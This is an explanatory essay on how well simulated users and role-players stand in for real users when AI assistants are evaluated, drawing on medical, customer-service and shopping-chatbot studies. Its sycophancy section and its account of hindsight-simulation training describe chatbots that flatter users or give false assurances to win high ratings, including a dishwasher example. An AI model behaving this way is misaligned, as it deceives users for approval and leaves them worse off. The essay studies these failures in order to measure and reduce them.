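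In the earlier studies with actors, AMIE was about as good as primary care doctors at diagnosis, and better in some respects. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues then tested it with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

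These patients had real symptoms, but the conditions were less demanding than in ordinary use. A doctor watched every chat over a video link and could stop it. Every patient was going to see another doctor within days, regardless of AMIE's responses. The researchers paid patients $25, and raised this to $50 when recruitment was slow. The study left out emergencies, mental health problems, known pregnancies and anyone who had only a phone to chat on.

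The main result from the actor studies mostly held with real patients. Clinicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the plans' safety and appropriateness, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 88 of 98 cases, judging by the patients' records eight weeks later.

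This is not a clean test of whether results from actors transfer, because AMIE had a newer underlying model than before and Brodeur and colleagues had adapted it to the clinic. The doctors could also read AMIE's conversation and its suggested diagnoses before they saw the patient, and most of those who answered a survey had done so. AMIE may therefore have improved the doctors' plans, or made them worse if its suggestions misled them.

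The study allows a cleaner comparison between patients and outsiders, because both the patients and a panel of clinicians rated the conversations on some of the same questions about communication. Most ratings from both groups were favourable, but the clinicians' were higher. The patients, who had just typed their symptoms into the system, were also asked about honesty and confidentiality, and relatively many of them chose a neutral answer.

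Even the patients' own ratings may be higher than AMIE would get if used alone. Patients rated it after the supervising doctor had talked to them and cleared up any mistakes, and a reassuring conversation with a doctor could have improved their opinion of the chatbot.

The researchers excluded two patients from the results. The clinic had booked each of them for one complaint, but during the chat it became clear that they wanted to discuss something else, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other, and the study's rules didn't allow either subject. The researchers had good safety reasons for excluding these patients, but the results therefore lack two conversations of a kind that scripted role-play is likely to miss, because an actor with a scenario knows from the start what the consultation is about.

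Research with actors has continued since. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) tested a version of AMIE that can see and hear the patient. Its main study used 100 scenarios, each with something to notice in the actor's appearance, voice or movements. Testing a new ability on actors first is sensible when a mistake could hurt someone, but evidence from real patients will then usually be about an older system.

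In the table, "real" means the more realistic of the two conditions, which in two of the studies was still an experiment with recruits.

| Study | Simulated condition | Real condition | Transfer tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | Recruits with assigned journeys | Public callers to the same system | Level | 80.7% of calls completed, against 67% |
| Black and colleagues | Speech researchers with scenarios | Public callers to three systems | Level and ranking | All three did worse live, and the top two changed places |
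| Buçinca and colleagues | Predicting the AI's advice | Deciding with the AI's help, in a study | Ranking of explanations | Proxy results did not predict decision results |
| BlenderBot 3 | Crowdworkers reading messages | Website visitors' clicks | Case by case | Agreement on 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes |
| Labat and colleagues | Outsiders labelling emotions | Role-players' own labels | Case by case | Average alpha of 0.21 |
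| Nie and colleagues, Versions 2–4 | Annotators comparing replies | Engagement in A/B tests | Ranking of new against old | Same direction each time, with very small margins |
| Nie and colleagues, Versions 8–15 | Training mainly on annotators' choices | Engagement in A/B tests | Result of training, in part | Six of eight rose on both measures |
| Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE against doctors | Actors, in earlier studies | Clinic patients | Ranking, loosely | Similar diagnoses, but doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective |
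| Brodeur and colleagues, conversation ratings | Clinicians reading transcripts | The patients themselves | Level | Clinicians gave higher ratings |

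## What happens when a language model plays the user

The actors who tested Google's medical chatbot weren't ill, but they were people, and people misread instructions, type carelessly and lose patience even when their problem is invented. Many developers now leave the person out too. They give a language model a written goal, such as returning an air purifier, and let it chat with the assistant. This is a second substitution, because the developer now simulates the person as well as the situation. For the airline, the total error has two parts:

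simulated user − traveller = (simulated user − role-player) + (role-player − traveller)

In the invented figures from earlier, 80% of role-players and 64% of travellers were satisfied. If 90% of simulated users were satisfied, the airline would overestimate travellers' satisfaction by 26 points, 10 from the gap between simulated users and role-players and 16 from the gap between role-players and travellers. If 64% of simulated users were satisfied, the two errors would cancel and the airline would get the right figure by luck.

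Bad judgments by a simulated user affect only the score, but if it writes unrealistic messages, it changes what the assistant has to respond to. Even a perfect judge would then be rating a conversation unlike one with a real user.

### Simulated customers and role-players

Zhou and colleagues compared human role-players with simulated users on τ-bench, a standard test for customer-service assistants that can look up orders and change bookings. Each task gives the customer a goal and the assistant a set of company rules. An automatic check counts the task as a success if the database ends up in the expected state. Three separate groups of role-players, 451 people in all, and 31 simulated users worked through the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the assistant.

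The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, reaching as high as 77.8%. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or behave like humans, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions.

The conversations suggest why the assistant had an easier time with simulated users. In one task, the user had to return an air purifier, and the assistant asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. One person replied "Daiki Johnson 80273", ran into an error, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the user, replied in full sentences, said that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o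 was polite in 49.0% of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. When the assistant made a mistake, simulated users tended to suggest something else, while a person might call the mistake ridiculous.

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores. Four cover how users talk, one covers how closely the assistant's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with people, and one covers how closely simulated users' ratings match people's. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

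Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index because it didn't talk much like a customer. Yet the assistant's success rate with Claude differed from its rate with people by an average of 8.1 percentage points across easy and hard tasks, no more than the rates with two groups of people differed from each other. A developer who only wants to estimate the success rate might reasonably prefer Claude to DeepSeek, whose average difference was 11.9 points.

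Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1 as a judge, having it rate conversations that the human participants had already rated themselves. It overestimated how human-like the assistant seemed by 55% of the length of the scale, and the assistant's overall performance by 18%. It also gave higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the assistant again. Its ratings were lower than theirs only for task completion, and only slightly.

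The model's ratings may be higher partly because it reads the conversation instead of taking part in it. The human clinicians who read AMIE's chats also gave higher ratings than the patients did. A fairer test of the model as a judge would compare its ratings with those of people who read the same transcripts.

The automatic check can't replace human judges either. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. So the difference between 63.6% and 77.8% reflects only database records, and customers' satisfaction might have changed by more or less.

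All 451 people were themselves role-playing, so the study measures only the first bracket in the equation above. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen the sessions and kept only those it classified as properly role-played, with the survey properly answered. This probably removed some people who cheated, but may also have removed some of the confused or careless people an assistant meets in real use. In the Pittsburgh bus study, recruits completed more calls than the public did. Nobody has measured whether shoppers differ from role-players in the same way. If they do, the two errors have the same sign, and an assistant that succeeds with 77.8% of simulated customers and 63.6% of role-players would succeed with fewer than 63.6% of real customers.

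Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points between the models playing the customer, so two companies could test the same assistant on the same tasks and report, for example, 60% and 69%.

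Simulated users made the assistant look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. Because these errors can offset each other, an overall average could look accurate for one mix of tasks but be wrong for another. Simulated users were also the least accurate substitutes for real users when those users spoke Indian English or African American Vernacular English, so an airline with many passengers from Mumbai would have a less reliable test than it would expect from the average.

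Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person by instructing it, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and get frustrated after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But it sounded uncertain twice as often as people did, and it showed less emotion than before, even though it had been told to get frustrated. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist, but finding it would require human conversations to compare against.

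### The same four models, ranked by people and by GPT-4o

The participants in *PRISM-X* chose their own topics, which makes them a little more like real users than people assigned a topic such as "air purifier". Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o stand in for the 530 returning participants, giving it what each had written two years earlier about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. The table shows the agreement figures from earlier alongside a simpler measure, how often GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model.

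| | Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | Agreement on single trials (Kendall's tau) | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Participants compared with themselves | – | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The last row, which compares participants' rankings with their own scores, is a sensible ceiling because a simulation can't be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves. Participants gave their rankings and scores in the same sitting, though, and would probably agree with themselves less after a week. GPT-4o got only a third of the way from guessing to this ceiling when it picked favourites from participants' own conversations, and a sixth of the way when it held the conversations itself.

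Part of the reason is that GPT-4o's choices depended heavily on the order in which it saw the models. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. People chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order for every trial, so this bias favoured no model overall. It distorted many individual choices but changed the averages little, which helps explain why the overall ranking was so good. A developer who always listed a new assistant first would have overestimated how good it was.

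GPT-4o also chose different topics from the ones people chose. It favoured long-running debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while only people raised abortion, British immigration or the news of that month. The contrast was greatest on emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most and the simulated ones were much alike. A test of how an assistant handles distress would miss much of that variety if it relied on simulated conversations.

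Kirk and colleagues had another language model score each side of the conversations for sycophancy from 1 to 10. People averaged 1.18, and simulated users averaged 3.41. The tested models were also somewhat more sycophantic with simulated users than with people.

When a person became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next reply, and the person then tended to flatter more in return. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model tended to flatter less. These statistical associations are modest, but they would matter to a company checking for another failure like the GPT‑4o update of April 2025. If it tested with simulated users, it might see too much flattery at the start and miss how flattery builds up with a person.

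### Comparisons with logs of real conversations

Instead of role-players, two studies from 2026 use logs of people who talked to chatbots for their own reasons. They therefore measure the combined effect of both substitutions, but only on what users write, because the logs contain no satisfaction ratings.

For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), Liu, Yun and colleagues selected about 1,000 conversations in 16 fields, from cybersecurity to songwriting. They summarised what each person was trying to do and gave that task to seven simulated users. Real people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulated users that relied on prompting averaged between 309 and 2,102. These six also revealed more about their supposed lives and expressed more joy, and simulated users generally gave the chatbot much more positive feedback. Praise and complaints typed into the chat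 are the closest thing to a rating in the logs, so this finding fits with the generous scores GPT-5.1 gave.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving the models a character suited to the task, such as an adult who has just learned that she has type 2 diabetes. This made the models less realistic in what personal information they revealed. GPT-5.2's distance from real users rose from 58.0 to 91.5, on a scale where 0 means that real and simulated users reveal the same kinds of information equally often. The model apparently brought up its character's life story because it had been given one, whereas a real patient may just ask what she can eat.

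*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real users in 5,000 logged conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user behaved, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers used software to sort these descriptions into 500 groups, then compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group, using a measure of divergence that is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

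Comparing real users with other real users who had similar goals provides a baseline. On coding, the divergence between the two groups of people was 0.028, while the closest simulated user, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246. On writing, the divergence was 0.020 for people and 0.411 for the closest simulated user, UserLM-8b, whose training data overlapped with the test.

Playing the user on the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some difficult behaviour, including rejecting a proposed solution and asking for another. It did not imitate terse users who just give orders, and it added greetings and thanks that real users rarely include.

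In both studies, the logged users had talked to older chatbots, while the simulated users talked to newer ones, and better answers naturally get more thanks and fewer complaints. Mehri and colleagues' baseline doesn't remove this problem, because both sets of real users came from the same logs. Some of the gap between 0.028 and 0.246 may therefore be due to the difference in chatbots.

Studies differ on which model plays the user most realistically. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users on coding in Mehri and colleagues' test but ranked 27th of 31 in the customer-service study. HumanLM, a small model trained to imitate people, practically tied with Gemini on coding but came last in customer service. The two studies measure different things, so both rankings could be right, but an airline can't assume that a model that imitates programmers well will also imitate its passengers well.

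Running several simulated users and looking for agreement is of limited help because the models will often make the same mistake. In Mehri and colleagues' data, many of the models behaved much more like one another than like people. Combining two that behaved differently, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, reduced the divergence from real users on coding only slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

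So far, simulated users have mostly been more pleasant than real ones. A more important difference, found in a study of medical advice, is that real people often fail to get the right answer from a model that can give it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written cases to act out at home. In one case, a student had a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would, and most searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

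When the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

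In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. Even when the models mentioned the right condition, many participants didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among them.

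Bean and colleagues then replaced each participant with a simulated one. The simulated patients scored better than the people and varied less, and their results were only weakly correlated with people's. Testing these chatbots on simulated patients would have given a developer little warning of which cases would go wrong with real people. Exam questions on the same medical topics gave no better warning.

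The participants weren't ill, so this too is a comparison with role-players. Someone with a real headache knows where it hurts without reading instructions and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened and in pain. Real patients could do better or worse than the participants, but they are unlikely to all describe their symptoms as completely as a language model does.

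The traveller in the departure hall can miss the answer in the same two ways. He may forget to mention that he has checked a suitcase, or overlook the one good flight in a list of four. A simulated traveller is less likely to do either, and would give the assistant a 5.

### The case for using them anyway

Simulated users are fast, and a developer can run them again after every change. The same simulated customer can talk to both the old and the new assistant without remembering the first conversation, which no person can do. Zhou and colleagues documented many faults in simulated users but still recommend them for quick experiments and broad comparisons between models.

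Studies with people are also an imperfect standard. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested whether software could learn someone's style from their edits to its summaries. Of the 76 people recruited, 30 remained after some dropped out and the researchers excluded others who rushed or didn't edit the first summary. With GPT-4o as the editor, both learning methods beat a version that learned nothing. With people, only one method improved over time, and the eight people who used it seemed mostly to be deleting sentences. The simulated and human results differ, but it isn't obvious that a developer should trust the human results.

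Another defence is that the simulations in these studies were crude. Kirk and colleagues say this of their own, which used GPT-4o and a written profile, and they point to newer methods that train a model specifically to act as a user. All the studies appeared in the first half of 2026, so none covers the latest models. But among the models they tested, more capable ones were not reliably more realistic. Mehri and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama behaved more like real users than a 70-billion-parameter one did. Companies mostly train models to be helpful, clear and polite, and more of that training seems unlikely to make them better at imitating an irritable customer.

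The strongest evidence for using simulated users is the overall ranking in *PRISM-X*, where GPT-4o differed from people only by swapping two models that people had also found hard to separate. Simulated users can probably tell a good assistant from a poor one, but they may not be able to distinguish two versions of the same assistant, which are usually much closer in quality.

Tests with simulated customers are also likely to be wrong about some kinds of improvement. Suppose the airline's new version is better at asking for missing details. A simulated customer who supplies her name, email address and booking number in the first message gives it nothing to ask about, so the improvement won't show. Speech researchers' tests of the bus line in 2010 similarly understated the benefit of System 4, whose careful questions helped the public far more than they helped experts. If the airline then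 trained its assistant with simulated customers, the assistant might stop asking questions altogether.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many versions with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field to see whether the ranking holds. For the airline, those people should include some real travellers, because comparing simulated users with role-players can't show whether either group behaves like real travellers.

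Before that, developers can use simulated customers to reject versions that are plainly broken. An assistant that books the wrong date for a patient customer with all her details ready is unlikely to do better with a tired one. But somebody should read the failed conversations before attributing the failures to the assistant, because the simulated customer sometimes causes them. In the customer-service study, some of the models specially trained to play the customer began by introducing themselves as the customer-service agent.

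## Designing simulated sessions that come closer to real use

After the airline has used simulated customers to rule out the broken versions of its assistant, it needs people to try the rest. Most will have to be role-players, since the airline can't schedule stranded travellers in advance. But it can still decide what the role-players do and what they know when they give a rating.

Survey researchers have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. Haghani and colleagues found 56 tests of remedies meant to make people's choices in surveys more realistic. Only about half of these tests compared the answers with choices made in more realistic conditions. The others compared surveys with and without the remedy, and usually counted the remedy as a success if people offered to pay less. This assumes the original answers were too high, but only slightly more than half of the studies that looked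 for hypothetical bias in such surveys clearly found it. Some remedies counted as successes may therefore have made accurate answers less accurate.

### Whose task, and which situations

The easiest task to set up is one printed on a card. Every participant gets the same problem, so the airline can compare two versions of the assistant directly. But a task is most realistic when it is something the participant already needs to do.

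A middle option is to build the task around something that has happened to the participant. A transport researcher might ask a commuter how she travelled to work, then ask whether she would still have taken the train if it had been ten minutes slower. In a test of this method by Chiu and Guevara, described by Haghani and colleagues, questions about imaginary journeys underestimated the value commuters put on their time, while questions based on their real journeys gave values statistically indistinguishable from those inferred from real choices. The result is promising but not settled, because such tests are very rare.

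The airline could recruit people whose flights it cancelled last year and ask them to rebook again. They would remember details that are not on any scenario card, such as a sister's wedding or a checked suitcase. But they would also remember how the trip turned out, and the airline would have to recreate the flights available that day.

If the airline uses cards, it should write them from its logs, because people who write tasks from memory tend to think of requests the assistant can handle. The cards should include requests with details missing and requests the assistant has to refuse. Someone has to read the logs and remove personal details, which is probably the main drawback. Hard cases can appear more often than in real use as long as the airline reweights the results afterwards.

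Role-players also need permission to give up, because real customers sometimes give up. In surveys about purchases, the equivalent is a reminder that people can buy nothing. Alemu and Olsen repeated this reminder before every choice in a study of unfamiliar foods, and it reduced or eliminated the bias, depending on the feature of the food. In a study of forest conservation by Varela and colleagues, giving the reminder once alongside a warning about exaggeration had no more effect than the warning alone. The airline could keep a button on the screen labelled "Stop and phone the airline instead".

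### Who judges

Participants should rate their own conversations, and they should resemble the people who will use the assistant. Researchers often recruit students because they are easy to find. *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, by Little, Broadbent and Berrens, covers 220 comparisons of hypothetical and real answers about money. About 60% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant gap. Studies that used only students were more likely to show a gap, but this result was weak and appeared in only one of the paper's two statistical models.

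Another option is to ask participants what other people would choose, which gives them less reason to make themselves look good. Haghani and colleagues cite a study in which this lowered offers to as little as 60% of what people offered when asked about themselves. Menapace and Raffaelli compared such answers with real purchases at a grocery shop and found that the method reduced the bias but didn't remove it. It might help with questions people find embarrassing. It is a poor way to measure ordinary satisfaction, because people are bad at guessing how satisfied somebody else was.

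### Putting something at stake

A researcher can give imaginary purchases real consequences by carrying out one of them at random. Suppose a participant makes 12 choices between products. At the end, the researcher draws one of the 12, and the participant gets the product she chose and pays its price. She doesn't know in advance which choice will count, so she has a reason to take all of them seriously.

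Economists often use answers paid out this way as the "real" choices in their comparisons, so those comparisons can't show how much error the method leaves.

The airline could promise one in every 200 participants the ticket that the assistant books for her. At £300 a ticket, this would cost £1.50 per participant. The chance of winning gives each participant a small reason to check the dates, but it doesn't reward her for giving an honest rating of 3 instead of a polite 5. It is easier to attach real consequences to a choice than to a rating. After a participant has tried both versions of the assistant, the airline could ask which one should book her ticket if she wins, and then use that version.

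A cheaper method is to persuade people that their answers will influence a decision, which economists call consequentiality. The researcher truthfully tells them who will read the results and what depends on them. In theory, if people believe their answers might affect both what happens and what they pay, their best strategy is to answer honestly. Little and colleagues note that this also depends on the question: it should hold for a binding vote on a public project, but not for a survey about launching a new product, where people can say yes just to have the option of buying it. In their data, votes on public goods were 31 percentage points less likely to show a significant gap than yes-or-no questions about private goods.

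Reminding people that their answers matter has had mixed results. Haghani and colleagues describe a renewable energy study by Oehlmann and Meyerhoff in which the reminder made no significant difference to what people would pay. In another renewable energy study, people who believed more strongly that the survey would influence policy offered more, while those who believed more strongly that they would have to pay offered less. People may also answer strategically, understating what they would pay if they think a company is using the survey to set a price.

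Rating an airline assistant is more like rating a new product than taking part in a public vote. A participant who likes the idea of the new version can overrate it to improve its chances, and she loses nothing by doing so. The airline shouldn't tell her that her rating will affect the decision unless that is true, and it shouldn't reveal which version it hopes will win.

### Longer sessions

A ten-minute session measures people's first impressions. Letting them come back over two weeks gives the novelty time to wear off, but it costs more and some participants drop out.

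Health researchers have tested the smaller change of giving people time to think. In a study of vaccines, Cook and colleagues gave half the respondents a night to consider the options. These respondents contradicted themselves less and offered less money. According to Haghani and colleagues, later studies found reductions of up to about 40%.

But time to think can also make the error larger. Tilley and colleagues asked people in Africa how much they would need to be paid to take part in programmes to improve public hygiene. When compared with real take-up, everyone's answer was too low, and the answers of those given time to think were even further off. A role-player who thinks overnight about an imaginary cancelled flight could likewise become more sure of a wrong guess, since she learns nothing new about the flight.

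### Asking after the consequences

A role-player could give a more informed rating if she knew what happened after the chat. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned this idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They worried that a chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of a chat learns to make customers optimistic instead of helping them choose well.

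Their main test was an online shop whose chatbot knows the features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. The method works as follows:

1. A customer, played by a language model, asks about a feature she needs and buys one product or none.
2. A "world model", here another use of a language model, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television she bought really has 8K resolution.
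3. A judge sees the conversation and the outcome, compares them with a visit to another shop, and picks the better service. The judge can be a person, but Liang and colleagues used a language model to produce the training data.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

The difference from ordinary feedback is whose beliefs determine the value of the conversation. In simplified form,

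value by foresight = Σ b(s) × U(s)

value by hindsight = Σ w(s) × U(s)

where s is a possible state of the world, U(s) is how well the customer does in it, b(s) is the probability she gives it after the chat, and w(s) is the probability the world model gives it. Say that buying the television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If she thinks the chances are even, the purchase looks worth 0. A false assurance from the chatbot that raises her estimate to 95% makes it look worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the world model knows that the television lacks 8K, its value by hindsight is −1 whatever the chatbot said. The chatbot can change b by lying, but it can't change w, because the world model doesn't see the conversation when it works out the facts.

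Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons and trained small Llama models on them, some with hindsight and some without. They scored a purchase −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed. If the product had the feature, the purchase scored at most 1, and less if the customer overpaid. Buying nothing scored 0. In one experiment with simulated customers, the model trained without hindsight got almost perfect satisfaction ratings but averaged −0.71, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. The model trained with hindsight averaged 0.18.

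They then recruited 200 people online, gave each of them a shopping task, and assigned them at random to one of two chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained without hindsight | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
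| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got about the same first rating, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. The second rating took perhaps a minute more, and an airline can add this step to a role-play session without training anything.

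The consequences are simulated too, so they can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by deceiving the customer. When they used a much weaker world model, the same small model they were training, the average score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But errors that are independent of the chatbot's answers can still do harm. If every simulated flight leaves on time, for example, training will favour an assistant that recommends 35-minute connections.

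The shop was also easy to simulate because the researchers had invented the products and knew every feature. An airline can check whether a flight had free seats, but not how a traveller would have felt after a night in the terminal. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. Their 200 participants also had no real use for a television, so the second ratings are role-players' opinions of an imaginary outcome.

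They also checked whether their simulated judge agreed with people. For each of ten scenarios, 30 people said which of two shops they preferred, and the judge's choice matched the majority every time. But ten scenarios are very few, and a judge that matches the majority 80% of the time would match it in all ten about one time in nine.

One of the paper's examples shows another way the method can fail. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. She bought it, and it met her requirement. Since the simulation normally revealed only the outcome of the customer's own purchase, she had no way to learn that the cheaper model also had adjustable racks. Similarly, a role-player who learns that she arrived the next afternoon may be satisfied unless the airline also tells her about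 the partner airline's seats that evening.

The outcome the airline shows therefore affects the rating. Showing every role-player a disaster, for example, would make the ratings too low. The airline should decide beforehand how to choose outcomes, ideally by drawing them from records of real trips in their real proportions.

### Warnings, oaths and certainty

The most common remedy in surveys is a warning, which economists call cheap talk. In a full script, researchers explain that people tend to answer differently when nothing is at stake, suggest why, and ask respondents to answer as if the situation were real. The airline's version might read: "People who test assistants often rate them higher than travellers do, perhaps because they have no flight to catch. Please give the rating you would give if you were really spending tonight at the airport."

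In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019) pooled 67 studies and found that such warnings reduced stated values by about 20% on average. If people overstate by 35%, a 20% cut leaves their answers 8% too high (1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08). If they weren't overstating, the same cut would make their answers 20% too low. Penn and Hu also found that warnings have a larger effect when the actual bias is larger, so the typical overcorrection may be smaller than 20%.

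Results vary a lot between studies, perhaps because "cheap talk" covers so many different texts. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, read the scripts in 172 articles. Only 10% contained all three parts, and 27% described the bias without explaining it or discussing its implications. Of 12 articles that tested whether the script worked, three found it clearly effective. In a study of apples that included real purchases, the script made a significant difference for only one feature. Haghani and colleagues cite other studies in which a warning worked only for people who found the task easy, or made choices less consistent.

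Penn and Hu found warnings more effective for public goods, but Atozou and colleagues, who looked at several kinds of remedy, found remedies more effective for private goods.

A warning also tells participants which way to move their ratings, so they may give a 4 instead of a 5 just to be cooperative. If they do this for both versions of the assistant, the average may become more accurate, but the comparison between the versions won't. A warning is therefore more useful to an airline that will launch any version that reaches 80% satisfaction than to one choosing between two versions. An airline also needs some evidence that testers rate its assistant too highly before it tells them so.

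A simpler method is an oath. Before the first question, participants promise on their honour to answer truthfully, usually by signing a form. In an imaginary auction run by Jacquemet and colleagues, people who had taken an oath bid more sincerely than people bidding with real money at stake. In another study, the average amount people said under oath that they would pay was indistinguishable from the average amount people actually paid. But when people chose among described products or journeys, an oath didn't change what they would pay in three of four tests. Those three tests had no real choices for comparison, so there may have been no bias to remove.

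An oath to rate honestly may discourage a role-player from giving the assistant a 4 to be nice. It won't help if she sincerely thinks the assistant deserves a 5 because she never faced the consequences of its mistakes, such as having to sleep at the airport.

Researchers can also correct people's answers afterwards by asking how certain they are. Someone who says she would donate £20 then rates her certainty from 1 to 10, and the researcher changes her "yes" to "no" if the number is too low. Haghani and colleagues describe a study by Champ and colleagues in which imaginary donations far exceeded real ones, but did not differ significantly from them when the researchers counted only people who were very certain.

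In Little and colleagues' analysis, this correction reduced the probability of a statistically significant gap by 68 percentage points, while a warning reduced it by 44. Each method was used in only about 20 comparisons, and a gap too small to be statistically significant can still matter.

The result depends on which certainty rating is used as the cut-off. Suppose 70 out of 100 role-players say they would use the assistant again. If 52 of them rate their certainty at 7 or more, 45 at 8 or more and 30 at 9 or more, the airline can report 70%, 52%, 45% or 30%. Researchers who already have the real answers can pick the cut-off that reproduces them, but an airline with only simulated answers doesn't know which cut-off would do so.

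Correcting for certainty can also increase bias. In a study of flood protection by Dekker and colleagues, allowing for uncertainty raised the amount people would pay, which probably made the bias worse. Beck and colleagues compared three ways of using certainty and concluded that an incorrect one can have this effect. It is also unclear how to recode a hesitant rating of 4 out of 5. And if people feel less sure about a new assistant because it is unfamiliar, the correction will count against it.

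The 56 tests that Haghani and colleagues reviewed concerned subjects such as food, the environment, health and transport, not conversations with AI. An airline can use the warnings, oaths and certainty questions, but it can't assume the percentages will hold for feedback on AI. Hindsight simulation is the only remedy here that has been tested directly on AI feedback, and that test used role-players.

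### From an imaginary trip to a real one

Suppose the airline's assistant also helps people plan trips. In the original study, crowd workers read a card, chat for ten minutes and give a score. In the redesigned trial, the airline recruits people who already intend to travel in the next two months but haven't booked, and randomly assigns each person to the old or the new assistant.

| Choice | Role-play study | Trial with real trips |
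|---|---|---|
| Task | Four days in Lisbon for under £600 | The trip the participant intends to take |
| Situations | Six cards written by the team | Whatever trips participants bring, sorted by type |
| Judge | Crowd workers | People about to book a trip |
| Stakes | None | Their own money and holiday |
| Length | Ten minutes | As many visits as they like over two weeks |
| Time of rating | End of the chat | End of planning, then three days after returning |
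| Question | "How satisfied were you?" | "Would you accept the same help again?" |

Participants get the same fee whether or not they book anything, so that nobody feels they have to book a trip to please the researchers. They can use other websites or stop using the assistant halfway through. Those who stop still get both questionnaires, because otherwise the results would cover only people who liked the assistant enough to stay. The airline also records whether participants booked what the assistant suggested, since people are less likely to book a trip than to give a high score just to be polite.

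Someone should check the plans for expensive mistakes, such as a missing visa, before participants pay. But the airline should record each participant's first rating before correcting anything, because a helpful correction could raise the rating, as may have happened with Google's medical chatbot.

The trial takes months instead of an afternoon. It also needs more people, because real trips differ more than cards do. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² participants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. To detect a difference of 0.2 points when the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the airline needs 400 people per version. If the variety of trips raises the standard deviation to 1.2, it needs 576. The airline could test with role-players first and save the trial for the last two versions.

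Several things still differ from deployment:

- The airline invited and paid the participants. Real users open the assistant because they want to, and some of these participants never would have.
- Participants know that researchers will read their chats, so they may not mention that they are short of money or are travelling to a job interview.
- A person checks their plans for expensive mistakes, so trusting the assistant is safer than it would normally be.
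- They may keep using an assistant they dislike for two weeks because they agreed to take part.
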